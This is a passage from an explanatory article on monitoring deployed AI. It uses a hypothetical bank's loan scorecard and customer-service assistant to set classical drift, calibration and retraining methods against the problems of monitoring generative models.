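# Monitoring and testing deployed generative AI compared with classical model monitoring

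## What does it mean to monitor a deployed model?

Monitoring a deployed model means measuring how it behaves on live traffic. Organisations test models before release, but the conditions of use keep changing afterwards. Customers ask for different things, prices move, or a supplier replaces a component. Monitoring is meant to show whether the model still does its job under the new conditions.

A classical model takes a fixed set of input fields and returns a defined output, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A generative model produces text, code, images or actions in response to a prompt, which can be anything a person types. Either kind of model is only one part of a system that also includes prompts, retrieved documents, tools, filters, settings and serving software. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources,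 Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) also count the people and procedures that act on the outputs as part of the system.

Monitoring deployed models grew out of software operations, where engineers have long tracked the response times, availability and error rates of websites and payment systems. By 2008, as Rao, Keller and colleagues recount in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), software developers were converging on DevOps, which builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole cycle of development and release. MLOps later did the same for classical machine-learning models. It needed new measurements, because a model can answer every request promptly and in the right format while getting worse at its task. Firms have since proposed LLMOps for language models and AgentOps for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. Rao and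 colleagues caution that the DevOps and MLOps tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require.

### Two systems at one bank

A hypothetical bank runs one classical model and one generative AI system. The classical model is a loan-default scorecard that the bank's own analysts built and periodically retrain. The generative system is a customer-service assistant that runs on a language model rented from a supplier and handles 100,000 conversations a day. All the bank's figures are invented, but the uses are ordinary. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, lists both credit decisions and customer service among the activities where its examiners may encounter AI.

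A woman applies to this bank for a car loan. Her application form and a credit bureau supply the scorecard's input fields, such as income, existing debts, years with her employer and missed payments. The scorecard is a logistic regression, which starts from a constant and adds or subtracts a weight for each field. Say the constant is −3.0, one missed payment in the past two years adds 0.8, six years with the same employer subtract 0.4, and the other fields cancel out. The total, z, is −2.6, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a default probability of 6.9 per cent. The bank lends to anyone below 8 per cent, so she gets the loan. If an analyst runs the same inputs through the same version tomorrow, the result will again be 6.9 per cent.

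The bank counts a loan as defaulted if the borrower falls 90 days behind within the first year, so it has the ground truth for this loan within twelve months. Ground truth is the real outcome, or in other settings the agreed correct answer, used to check an output.

That evening a man writes to the assistant. He has lost his card abroad, wants a new one sent to his hotel, and asks what it will cost. Before his message reaches the language model, the bank's software combines it with other text to form the prompt. The prompt starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every user's message, such as an order to discuss only the bank's own products. Next, the software searches the bank's help pages for passages about lost cards and adds the best matches, including the fee table. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, and then his question.

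The language model treats the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From that sequence it computes a score s for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = e^(s(i)/T) / Σ e^(s(j)/T), where the sum runs over all tokens j.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

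T is the temperature, and raising it makes the model more likely to draw less probable options. Suppose the answer so far reads "A replacement card costs", and at T = 1 the model gives the correct "10" a probability of 0.70, "15" 0.20 and "25" 0.10. Lowering T to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, giving roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Of a thousand customers with exactly this prompt, about 300 would read a wrong fee at T = 1 and about 90 at T = 0.5. The bank includes the fee table in the prompt to push the probability of the correct figure towards one. This random draw explains the observation by Rao and colleagues that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to a range of behaviours.

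The assistant can also take actions through tools, which are programs the operator has connected to it. When the man asks it to freeze the lost card, the model generates a structured command instead of a sentence, and the bank's software executes the command through a tool. The result is added to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

Filters check a model's inputs and outputs. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the filters in Azure OpenAI Service as classification models that grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. Optional detectors look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. None of these checks would catch an answer that gives the wrong fee.

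The man reads that his card will cost 10 dollars and arrive in three days, so he extends his hotel booking to wait for it. If delivery takes six days, the bank won't find the error in its repayment records, and the man may not complain.

A bank can take measurements at many points along these two paths. Naveed and colleagues divide a machine-learning system into five layers: data preparation, the model's step from input to output, the orchestration of multi-step agents, the computing infrastructure, and the business process that uses the result. A fault in one layer can cause problems in another. For example, a broken income feed can give the scorecard bad data and lead to a bad loan, even though the model itself works correctly. None of the 94 sources in the review monitored all five layers, and only eight monitored four.

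### Validation, testing, monitoring and intervention

People who discuss oversight often use "monitoring" for four different activities. The bank does all four, at different times and for different reasons.

Validation is the judgement that a model is fit for its purpose. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators in April 2026, generally places validation before a model's first use. Reviewers examine the model's design, data and assumptions, and identify its limitations. The regulators allow for a model to be used before validation when the business need is urgent, but advise limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

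Testing runs a model on cases that somebody chose, with no customer waiting for the results. For the scorecard, analysts hold back some borrowers when they fit the weights and then check the predictions for those borrowers (an out-of-sample test), or they use loans from a different period (an out-of-time test). For the assistant, staff might write 500 questions with agreed answers. Running those questions every night and after every change to the system is continuous testing.

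In monitoring, the bank measures how the system handles the applications and conversations that customers bring to it, and compares the results with a baseline, which is reference data or a score from a period when the system worked acceptably. The Federal Reserve describes ongoing monitoring as an evaluation of whether a model still performs as expected, given possible changes in products, clients or market conditions. Some writers, such as Rao and colleagues, use the word for any measurement of a system after deployment, which would include the nightly run of 500 questions. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing practices, because a system can pass all 500 questions and still fail on a question that customers have only recently started asking.

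Intervention changes the system or what happens to its output. The bank can block an answer, pass the conversation to an employee, switch off a tool or restore yesterday's system prompt. With the scorecard, it can lower the cut-off or retrain the model. Naveed and colleagues make this the last of six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyse, respond). They count a technique as a response only if it changes the system or sets a change in motion, so an alert alone does not qualify. A filter can also intervene without giving the bank any information, if it blocks answers but does not log them.

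US regulators address the bank's two systems in separate documents. The April guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, so it applies only to the scorecard, and it sets no enforceable standards. The framework that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026 applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It places performance monitoring under "oversight", testing under "assurance", and measures that prevent unsafe actions under "control".

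### Three speeds

A check can come before the harm, shortly after it, or much later.

An in-line check finishes before the user sees an output or the system carries out an action. Amazon's Bedrock service works this way by default. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the filter holds back each portion of an answer until the scan is complete, which adds some delay.

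Near-real-time monitoring happens within minutes of an event, too late to stop it but early enough to limit repetition. For example, IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI reviews the sessions of its internal coding agents within 30 minutes of their completion. A monitor built with the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model checks the agents' tool use and reasoning and refers suspicious cases to people.

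Periodic review follows a fixed schedule, such as weekly or quarterly. The scorecard's performance report is one example. The Federal Reserve sets no interval and lets the frequency depend on the nature of the model, the arrival of new data and how important the output is.

The assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, or about 70 a minute. Suppose a careless edit to the system prompt makes one answer in a hundred wrong. If staff discover and reverse the edit after half an hour, about 20 customers will have received a wrong answer. If nobody notices until the weekly review, about 7,000 will have. An in-line check might stop every wrong answer, provided it could recognise the error before the customer read it. The weekly reviewers, however, can compare thousands of conversations and find patterns that aren't visible in any single answer.

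"Real-time" can mean different things in this literature. Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring into scheduled, real-time and hybrid, and their real-time category covers everything that runs continuously as data or predictions arrive. That includes both a filter that withholds an answer from a customer and an alarm that goes off five minutes after the customer has read it.

### Six things to monitor

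The bank has to decide what to measure. NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, sorts the options into six categories. Rao and colleagues wrote it for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency. The examples below apply the categories to the bank's assistant.

| Category | What it asks | Example from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled fee answers that match the current price list |
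| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Seconds until an answer begins; share of requests that time out at the supplier |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | How often customers rephrase the same question or ask for an employee |
| Security | Can attackers break or misuse it? | Number of messages that try to extract another customer's balance |
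| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws, standards and rules? | Share of loan conversations that include the disclosures the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether, over a year, customers in financial difficulty end up with costlier credit |

The authors acknowledge that the categories can overlap. For example, a wrong fee is a functionality failure, and it is also a compliance failure where the law requires accurate prices.

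Staff at the centre compiled the list from papers and workshops. They began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly by having three language models classify the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one for 33 federal employees, one for 26 invited outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from companies, universities and other organisations. These figures add up to 216, but an appendix gives the total attendance as over 250, and the acknowledgements give the number of outside experts as about 200. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements by theme, while the reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations in the published document come from notes.

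This method is good at finding out what practitioners worried about in mid-2025, but it cannot show how often any kind of monitoring catches a failure. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop participants' remarks than of the papers' content, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Operations and compliance received less attention in both the remarks and the papers.

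## How are classical models monitored and retrained?

The bank's loan-default scorecard goes through the same cycle as most classical models. Staff check the incoming data, compare the applicants and predictions with a baseline, and wait to see who repays. If the predictions turn out wrong, they look for the cause, repair or replace the model, and compare the new version with the old one before releasing it. The bank may not know for a year whether a loan was a mistake, so most of the statistics below are meant to help staff detect problems sooner.

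Suppose the scorecard handles 10,000 applications a month. A typical South African bank can easily score more than that for a new product, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023).

### Checking the data

A broken data feed is often the simplest explanation for strange predictions. Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, many of whom ran simple automatic checks on live data. These checks test whether every record has the expected columns, whether values lie within set bounds (a negative age would fail), and whether the share of blanks stays low.

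Wrong values that look normal get past these checks. For example, the credit bureau might change its file format so that the bank's software reads "missed payments" as zero for everyone. The woman who applied for a car loan had one missed payment, which added 0.8 to her total. Without it, z falls from −2.6 to −3.4 and her default probability from 6.9 to 3.2 per cent. Bounds checks won't catch the error, because zero is a normal value for that field. The bank has to compare whole distributions to notice that none of this week's applicants has a missed payment on record, when one in five usually does.

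### Data drift and concept drift

Even when the data are clean, the conditions they describe can change. Here x is an applicant's input fields and y is the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of applicants who come to the bank, while concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability that an applicant with fields x will default. The scorecard estimates P(y|x), so data drift alone doesn't make its estimate for a given borrower any less accurate.

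A hypothetical scorecard has a single field, which records whether the borrower has missed a payment in the past two years. When analysts built it, a fifth of borrowers had missed one. Six per cent of those borrowers defaulted, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

| | Share with a missed payment | Default rate with / without one | Predicted defaults per 10,000 loans | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
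| Baseline | 20% | 6% / 2% | 280 | 280 |
| Data drift | 40% | 6% / 2% | 360 | 360 |
| Concept drift | 20% | 9% / 3% | 280 | 420 |

Under data drift, twice as many borrowers have a missed payment and the bank loses more money, but the scorecard predicted those losses correctly. Under concept drift, perhaps after a sharp rise in interest rates, the borrowers look exactly as they did before, so the inputs and predictions don't change. The scorecard still forecasts 280 defaults, which is 140 too few.

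Data drift is harmless here because the scorecard was accurate for the group that grew. If it had always been inaccurate for self-employed borrowers, and their share of applications tripled, its average error would rise even though P(y|x) had stayed the same.

Researchers have also seen harmless drift in practice. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a hospital prediction tool for a year. The patient population shifted substantially during the pandemic, but this did not significantly affect the tool's performance. The researchers acknowledge that a year was a short time to see much change.

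### The population stability index

Banks usually measure drift by sorting applicants into bins and comparing the share in each bin with the share at the time when analysts built the model. They do this for the input fields and also for the predictions, where a shift goes by the name of prediction drift. The most common summary is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here e is the expected share of a bin, a is its actual share now, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose the bank sorts its predictions into low, medium and high risk. The expected shares were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and this month's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

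- Low risk: (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.022
- Medium risk: (0.3 − 0.3) × ln(0.3/0.3) = 0
- High risk: (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.041

The PSI is about 0.063. No term can be negative, so shifts in different bins never cancel out the way they can in a cruder measure such as the average predicted probability. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that one field may push predictions up while another pushes them down, so an analyst who looks only at the average will conclude that nothing has changed.

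Under the usual thresholds, which du Pisanie and colleagues attribute to Lewis, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The bank's PSI of 0.063 therefore counts as no substantial change, although the share of high-risk applicants has grown by half. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest another measure, which divides each bin's change by √(e(1 − e)) and averages the results, weighted by e. For the bank's three bins it is 0.15, which is above the 0.1 threshold they recommend for practical significance.

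The thresholds have a weak statistical basis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use them without reference to error rates, meaning how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change. It is possible to work these out. If both samples come from the same unchanged population, the PSI is still slightly above zero by luck. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give its approximate distribution in that case:

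PSI ~ χ²(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

B is the number of bins, n and m are the sizes of the two samples, and χ²(B − 1) is the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. In a test of the formula on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples, each with 500 cases and ten bins, the average PSI was 0.0183, compared with a theoretical value of 0.0180.

The formula shows that a fixed threshold does not suit all sample sizes. With ten bins and 200 applicants in each sample, the PSI will exceed 0.1 about 35 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, it will exceed 0.0034 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, so a PSI of 0.1 is about thirty times as large as a shift that a statistical test would already flag. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) likewise criticises the customary approach for prompting too many rebuilds when samples are small and too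 few when they are large.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected cases in every bin. An empty bin makes the PSI infinite. For small samples, they prefer a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because it handles empty bins better and produces fewer false alarms. It is also a little less sensitive. In their simulations with samples of 200, it detected a real shift 27 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the PSI.

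### When the sample is too large

A significance test is an alternative to the rules of thumb, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard choice. It adds up the expected and actual shares from the lowest bin to the highest and takes the largest gap between the two running totals. The bank's expected totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and its actual totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, so the statistic is 0.1. The test then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the population hadn't changed.

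In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, half the customers were men when the bank built its model, and 50.5 per cent are men in a new sample of 100,000. Treating the original share as exact, they calculate a p-value of 0.15 per cent, so the test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. Yet a change of half a percentage point is too small to justify rebuilding a scorecard. A significance test checks whether the population has changed at all, and with enough customers it nearly always detects a change. The test also needs bins with a natural order, which rules out fields such as whether someone applied online, by phone or at a branch.

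How large a change the bank should care about depends on how the change affects its lending. The bank has to decide this separately, because neither kind of threshold determines it.

### Catching a slow change

A monthly PSI report compares one month with the baseline and then starts afresh. A small shift that lasts for months can stay below the limit in every report. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time:

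S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

In this formula, x(t) is the latest measurement, k is the allowance for ordinary fluctuation, and h is the alarm limit. The maximum prevents a run of low values from offsetting a later rise. The bank needs a second chart with the signs reversed to detect a fall.

Suppose the bank tracks the weekly share of applicants in the high-risk bin. The baseline is 20 per cent, and with 2,500 applications a week, chance alone gives the share a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. Analysts set k to 0.4 points and h to 3.2. Over six weeks the share is 20.3, 21.2, 20.6, 21.5, 21.0 and 21.4 per cent, so S is 0, 0.8, 1.0, 2.1, 2.7 and 3.7. The last value exceeds h and sets off the alarm, even though no single week was as much as two standard deviations above the baseline.

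A higher h means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With these settings, and if the weekly fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, the bank can expect a false alarm about once every 340 weeks. A lasting rise of 0.8 points takes a little over eight weeks to detect on average. Raising h to 4.0 increases the time between false alarms to about 930 weeks and the average delay to a little over ten. For a single chart, that is a good trade. The same arithmetic applies to any series of numbers, including quality grades for a chatbot's answers.

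The chart needs a fixed baseline, but adaptive-window detectors such as ADWIN do not. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the older values. The window grows while ADWIN detects no change, which makes small shifts easier to detect. The bank should still keep its original data, because after a change ADWIN uses the new population as the baseline for later comparisons.

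### Too many alarms

Banks usually run more than one chart. A bank with 40 charts at the lower limit can expect a false alarm roughly every eight weeks, and many teams set their limits far less carefully. Shankar and colleagues found engineers who had placed alerts on every input and output column. One engineer described colleagues as "getting bombed" with alerts. Another estimated that 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. Some teams silenced alerts, which risked missing a real drop in performance, and one company built another model to filter them.

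Those interviews date from 2022 or earlier, but the problem has persisted. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), and 77 per cent of them monitored their live systems. Participants who described their difficulties still complained of false alarms, alert fatigue and the work of setting thresholds. About 40 per cent of all participants said that finding and fixing a problem took three days or more. These figures are only a rough guide to classical practice, because the researchers recruited mostly through LinkedIn messages and a paid panel, and many participants worked with generative AI.

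There is little evidence about whether the monitors themselves work. A 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 contained no formal evaluation.

### Waiting for the outcome

Once the bank knows which borrowers defaulted, it can check the model's predictions against outcomes instead of inferring from the inputs how well the model is working. But that takes twelve months, so loans made in January 2026 don't have complete outcomes until January 2027.

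The harm from this delay depends on what has changed. A recession affects existing borrowers as well as new ones, so missed payments start to show within months. A change confined to new applicants takes longer to surface. If a loan broker begins coaching customers to overstate their income, the bank may keep lending for most of a year before it sees the full damage.

The bank can use early arrears to spot a problem sooner than defaults would reveal it. It counts how many new borrowers are 30 days behind after four months and compares them with last year's borrowers at the same point in their loans. If the share has risen from 1.2 to 1.8 per cent, something is probably wrong. The comparison assumes that early arrears still turn into defaults at the old rate, which a new payment-holiday scheme would change.

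When the outcomes arrive, analysts check calibration, or whether predicted probabilities match the actual default rate. Sample size matters here too. Du Pisanie and colleagues use the example of 100 customers with an average default probability of 5 per cent. The expected number of defaults is five, but eight or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. In the concept-drift example, by contrast, the scorecard predicted 280 defaults in 10,000 loans and 420 occurred. The standard deviation is about 17 defaults, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

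The bank can test its scorecard before a whole year's loans have matured. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) proposes prequential testing, in which analysts check each prediction as its outcome comes in. The error is 1 − 0.069 = 0.931 if the woman with the car loan defaults and −0.069 if she repays. These errors average zero for a well-calibrated scorecard, so analysts can track them with a CUSUM chart.

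The bank turned away every applicant at or above 8 per cent, so it can't find out whether they would have repaid. It can also change the outcomes it does see. If staff phone the riskier borrowers and offer them easier terms, some who would have defaulted will pay, and the scorecard will seem to have overestimated their risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes the same problem in hospitals, where clinicians who act on a prediction alter the outcomes that evaluators later use to judge it.

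### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* that monitoring teams use drift in inputs and predictions as a stand-in for performance while labels are missing. The bank can also estimate the performance itself if it is willing to make some assumptions.

The simplest method takes the model's probabilities at face value. If the scorecard approves 1,000 loans with an average default probability of 3 per cent, the estimate is 30 bad approvals. Importance weighting instead reuses past borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows. It gives each of them a weight that reflects how common such borrowers are now:

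w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

In the data-drift example, the share of borrowers with a missed payment rose from 20 to 40 per cent, so each past borrower with a missed payment gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2. The share of other borrowers fell from 80 to 60 per cent, so each of them gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The estimated default rate is then 0.2 × 2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 2% = 3.6 per cent, which is correct.

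Both methods assume that P(y|x) stays the same. Weighting also requires overlap between old and new borrowers. If the bank starts lending to students for the first time, its records contain no student borrowers to give extra weight to.

Under concept drift, either method would return 2.8 per cent when the true rate is 4.2. The applicants and predictions are identical to those of the baseline year, so any formula that uses only them must give the same answer for both years. Other methods rely on a different assumption, for example that defaulters still have the same characteristics as before and only their number has changed. The bank can then estimate the new default rate from a shift in the predictions. But it can't tell from unlabelled data alone which assumption is true, so it still needs the outcomes.

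### Finding the cause

A drift alarm doesn't identify the cause of the drift. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a field that marks people as risky if they have had more than two credit enquiries in two months. When a new lender enters the market and looks up every potential customer for a marketing campaign, each of them gets an extra enquiry on file. The field then shows a large shift, although nobody has become a worse borrower. Retraining after every drift alarm would therefore be a mistake. If the missed-payments feed has broken, for example, retraining fits the model to faulty data.

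Analysts look at the data pipeline before they touch the model. If the pipeline is sound, they break the errors down by region, product or type of customer to see where the errors are concentrated. Shankar and colleagues found that nearly every method engineers used to isolate faults was some version of this breakdown.

A model's performance can fall on one measure while barely changing on others. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a logistic regression that predicts whether a US veteran will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The study applied the original weights, fitted on data from 2016, to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans. Accuracy, the share of all classifications that were right, barely changed between the 2016 and 2020 scores. The AUROC also barely changed. It is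 the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. But the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, fell from 18.3 to 14.3 per cent.

Almost all of the fall occurred because hospitalisation and death together became rarer, dropping from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent of patients, while the study kept flagging the top tenth of patients every year. Because there were fewer cases to find, more of the flagged patients were false positives. The model still caught about 48 per cent of cases at both ends of the period. Kolla and colleagues also saw no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Most of the change came with the pandemic, so a fixed yearly review could easily have happened at the wrong time.

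### Recalibrating or retraining

Recalibration adjusts a model's outputs and leaves its inner weights alone. In the concept-drift example, the default rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent in one group and from 6 to 9 per cent in the other. The odds of default rose by roughly half in both, so the scorecard still ranks borrowers correctly but underestimates every probability. Adding 0.4 to the constant of a logistic regression multiplies the odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5. This correction would move the constant in the bank's full scorecard from −3.0 to −2.6. The estimated probability of default for the woman with the car loan would rise from 6.9 to 10.0 per cent, and the bank would now refuse her.

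Retraining re-estimates the weights from newer data. The bank needs this if some fields have become more or less informative. For example, years with the same employer may no longer predict much because so many people now work freelance. Kolla and colleagues suggest recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. The Federal Reserve leaves the choice between adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment to each bank. Recalibration wouldn't have changed which veterans were on the high-risk list, because the list depended on rank and the usual corrections don't change the ranking.

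Teams often retrain on whatever schedule is convenient. Engineers told Shankar and colleagues about schedules ranging from hourly to every few months, and none reported a scientific method for setting them. One team started a new training run whenever the last one finished, every three to four hours. Engineers who retrained frequently were not very worried about gradual drift and worried more about corrupted or missing data.

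That approach suits a service that gets outcomes quickly, such as a recommendation system that immediately records whether someone clicks. It is less useful for the scorecard, because the newest loans with complete outcomes are a year old. If analysts include loans from six months ago and label every borrower who hasn't defaulted yet as good, the new model will underestimate the risk. One of the engineers described a bug of this type, in which the training process ignored the delay between predictions and outcomes. It makes more sense to retrain the scorecard when the calibration check fails and enough recent loans have matured. A yearly review can catch problems that the check misses.

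### Champion and challenger

Before replacing the current model with the retrained one, the bank runs both on the same applications, calling the current model the champion and the retrained one the challenger. The challenger usually starts in shadow mode, where the bank records its predictions without acting on them. Once the outcomes arrive, analysts can compare the two models' calibration and AUROC.

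The bank can look at the disagreements straight away. Out of 10,000 applicants, the challenger might accept 300 whom the champion refuses and refuse 250 whom the champion accepts. The 250 will get loans, so the bank will eventually learn whether the challenger was right to refuse them. It won't learn whether the 300 would repay unless it lends to some of them. It could do this by letting the challenger decide a small random share of applications and accepting the possible losses.

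If the challenger wins, the bank can release it in stages and keep the champion as a fallback. Engineers told Shankar and colleagues that they kept old or simpler models for this purpose because finding a fault in a live model can take a long time.

### The Epic sepsis models

The best-known failure of classical monitoring involved a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was a form of logistic regression, like the scorecard, and it recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

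Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital system compared the scores from Epic's sepsis prediction model with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed* that the researchers found an AUROC, a measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk, of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

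Part of the gap came from a disagreement about ground truth. A member of the research team said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes while the researchers used a different definition of its onset and timing. The researchers also excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. This matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

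The pandemic then changed the patient population. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021).

These findings concern the first version of the model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, built from decision trees, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one kept scoring in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients, much as a bank compares champion and challenger models. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92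 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

The comparison may favour the new version somewhat, because its alerts could have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, since the recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch.

Even the better model needed local checking. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 74 and 87 per cent of the flagged encounters didn't involve sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients and limit repeat alerts. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

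## Which assumptions of classical monitoring fail for generative models?

Comparisons of classical and generative monitoring usually set a small predictive model that a company built itself against a large language model that it rents. Those two systems differ in who controls the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. They also differ in how far the input can steer the output. The bank could run a system in any of these four cells:

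| | Fixed input fields | Open prompts |
|---|---|---|
| **The bank controls the weights** | The loan-default scorecard | An open-weight language model, which anyone can download, tuned by the bank on old customer emails and run on its own servers |
| **A supplier controls the weights** | A credit score purchased from a credit bureau | The customer-service assistant |

Unexpected model changes come from using a vendor's model, whether or not it is generative. A bank that buys a classical credit score faces them too, because the bureau can release a new version that ranks borrowers differently. Running a language model on its own servers lets the bank prevent such changes, but the inputs remain unpredictable because customers can still type anything into an open prompt.

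### Inputs have a stable set of fields

Every loan application has the same fields, so analysts can sort a month's applicants into bins and calculate a population stability index (PSI). The bank's assistant receives free text, which has no natural bins. The bank can group messages by topic and count the messages in each group, but this ignores differences in wording, which can change the assistant's answer.

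Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured this on eight open-weight models. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and had a language model reword them. Another model discarded any rewording that changed the correct answer, leaving an average of about 20 per problem. One problem gave the thicknesses of four books and asked for the total, which is 188 millimetres. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved it in the original wording and in an elaborately polite one. When the rewording split the question into several smaller ones, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

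On the grade-school maths benchmark, Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of the problems as originally worded, but only 38.2 per cent in every wording and 99.2 per cent in at least one. The 38.2 per cent understates how often a single customer would get a correct answer, because a problem counts as failed if the model gets any one wording wrong. A model that answered each wording correctly 95 per cent of the time, with random errors, would get all of 20 wordings right for only 36 per cent of problems. The figures for single rewordings are easier to interpret. Across all models and benchmarks, splitting a problem into smaller questions turned 48.9 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones, and adding whitespace did so for 11.7 per cent.

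Older studies reported even larger effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites one in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites another, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, where paraphrasing changed the models' ranking, which would matter to a bank choosing a supplier.

Some of this variation came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions, varying only the instructions around them across 12 templates. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under a conventional method that compares the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model instead judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage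 points to 0.5, and the ranking of the models became much more stable.

Rigid scoring can't explain the results of Thakur and colleagues, who also used a model judge, although no human checked its verdicts or the reworded problems. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. When people graded a sample of the answers collected by Hua and colleagues, they reached the same verdict across all 12 templates for 73 per cent of the questions. For the other 27 per cent, some templates produced right answers and others wrong ones. The bank may therefore see the same score every week and still give two customers different answers to the same question.

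### The same input gives the same output

The scorecard gives the car-loan applicant the same result every time, but the assistant samples at random, so its answer can change from run to run. An operator can make the sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. The operator can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the highest-scoring token. In theory, each prompt then has exactly one answer.

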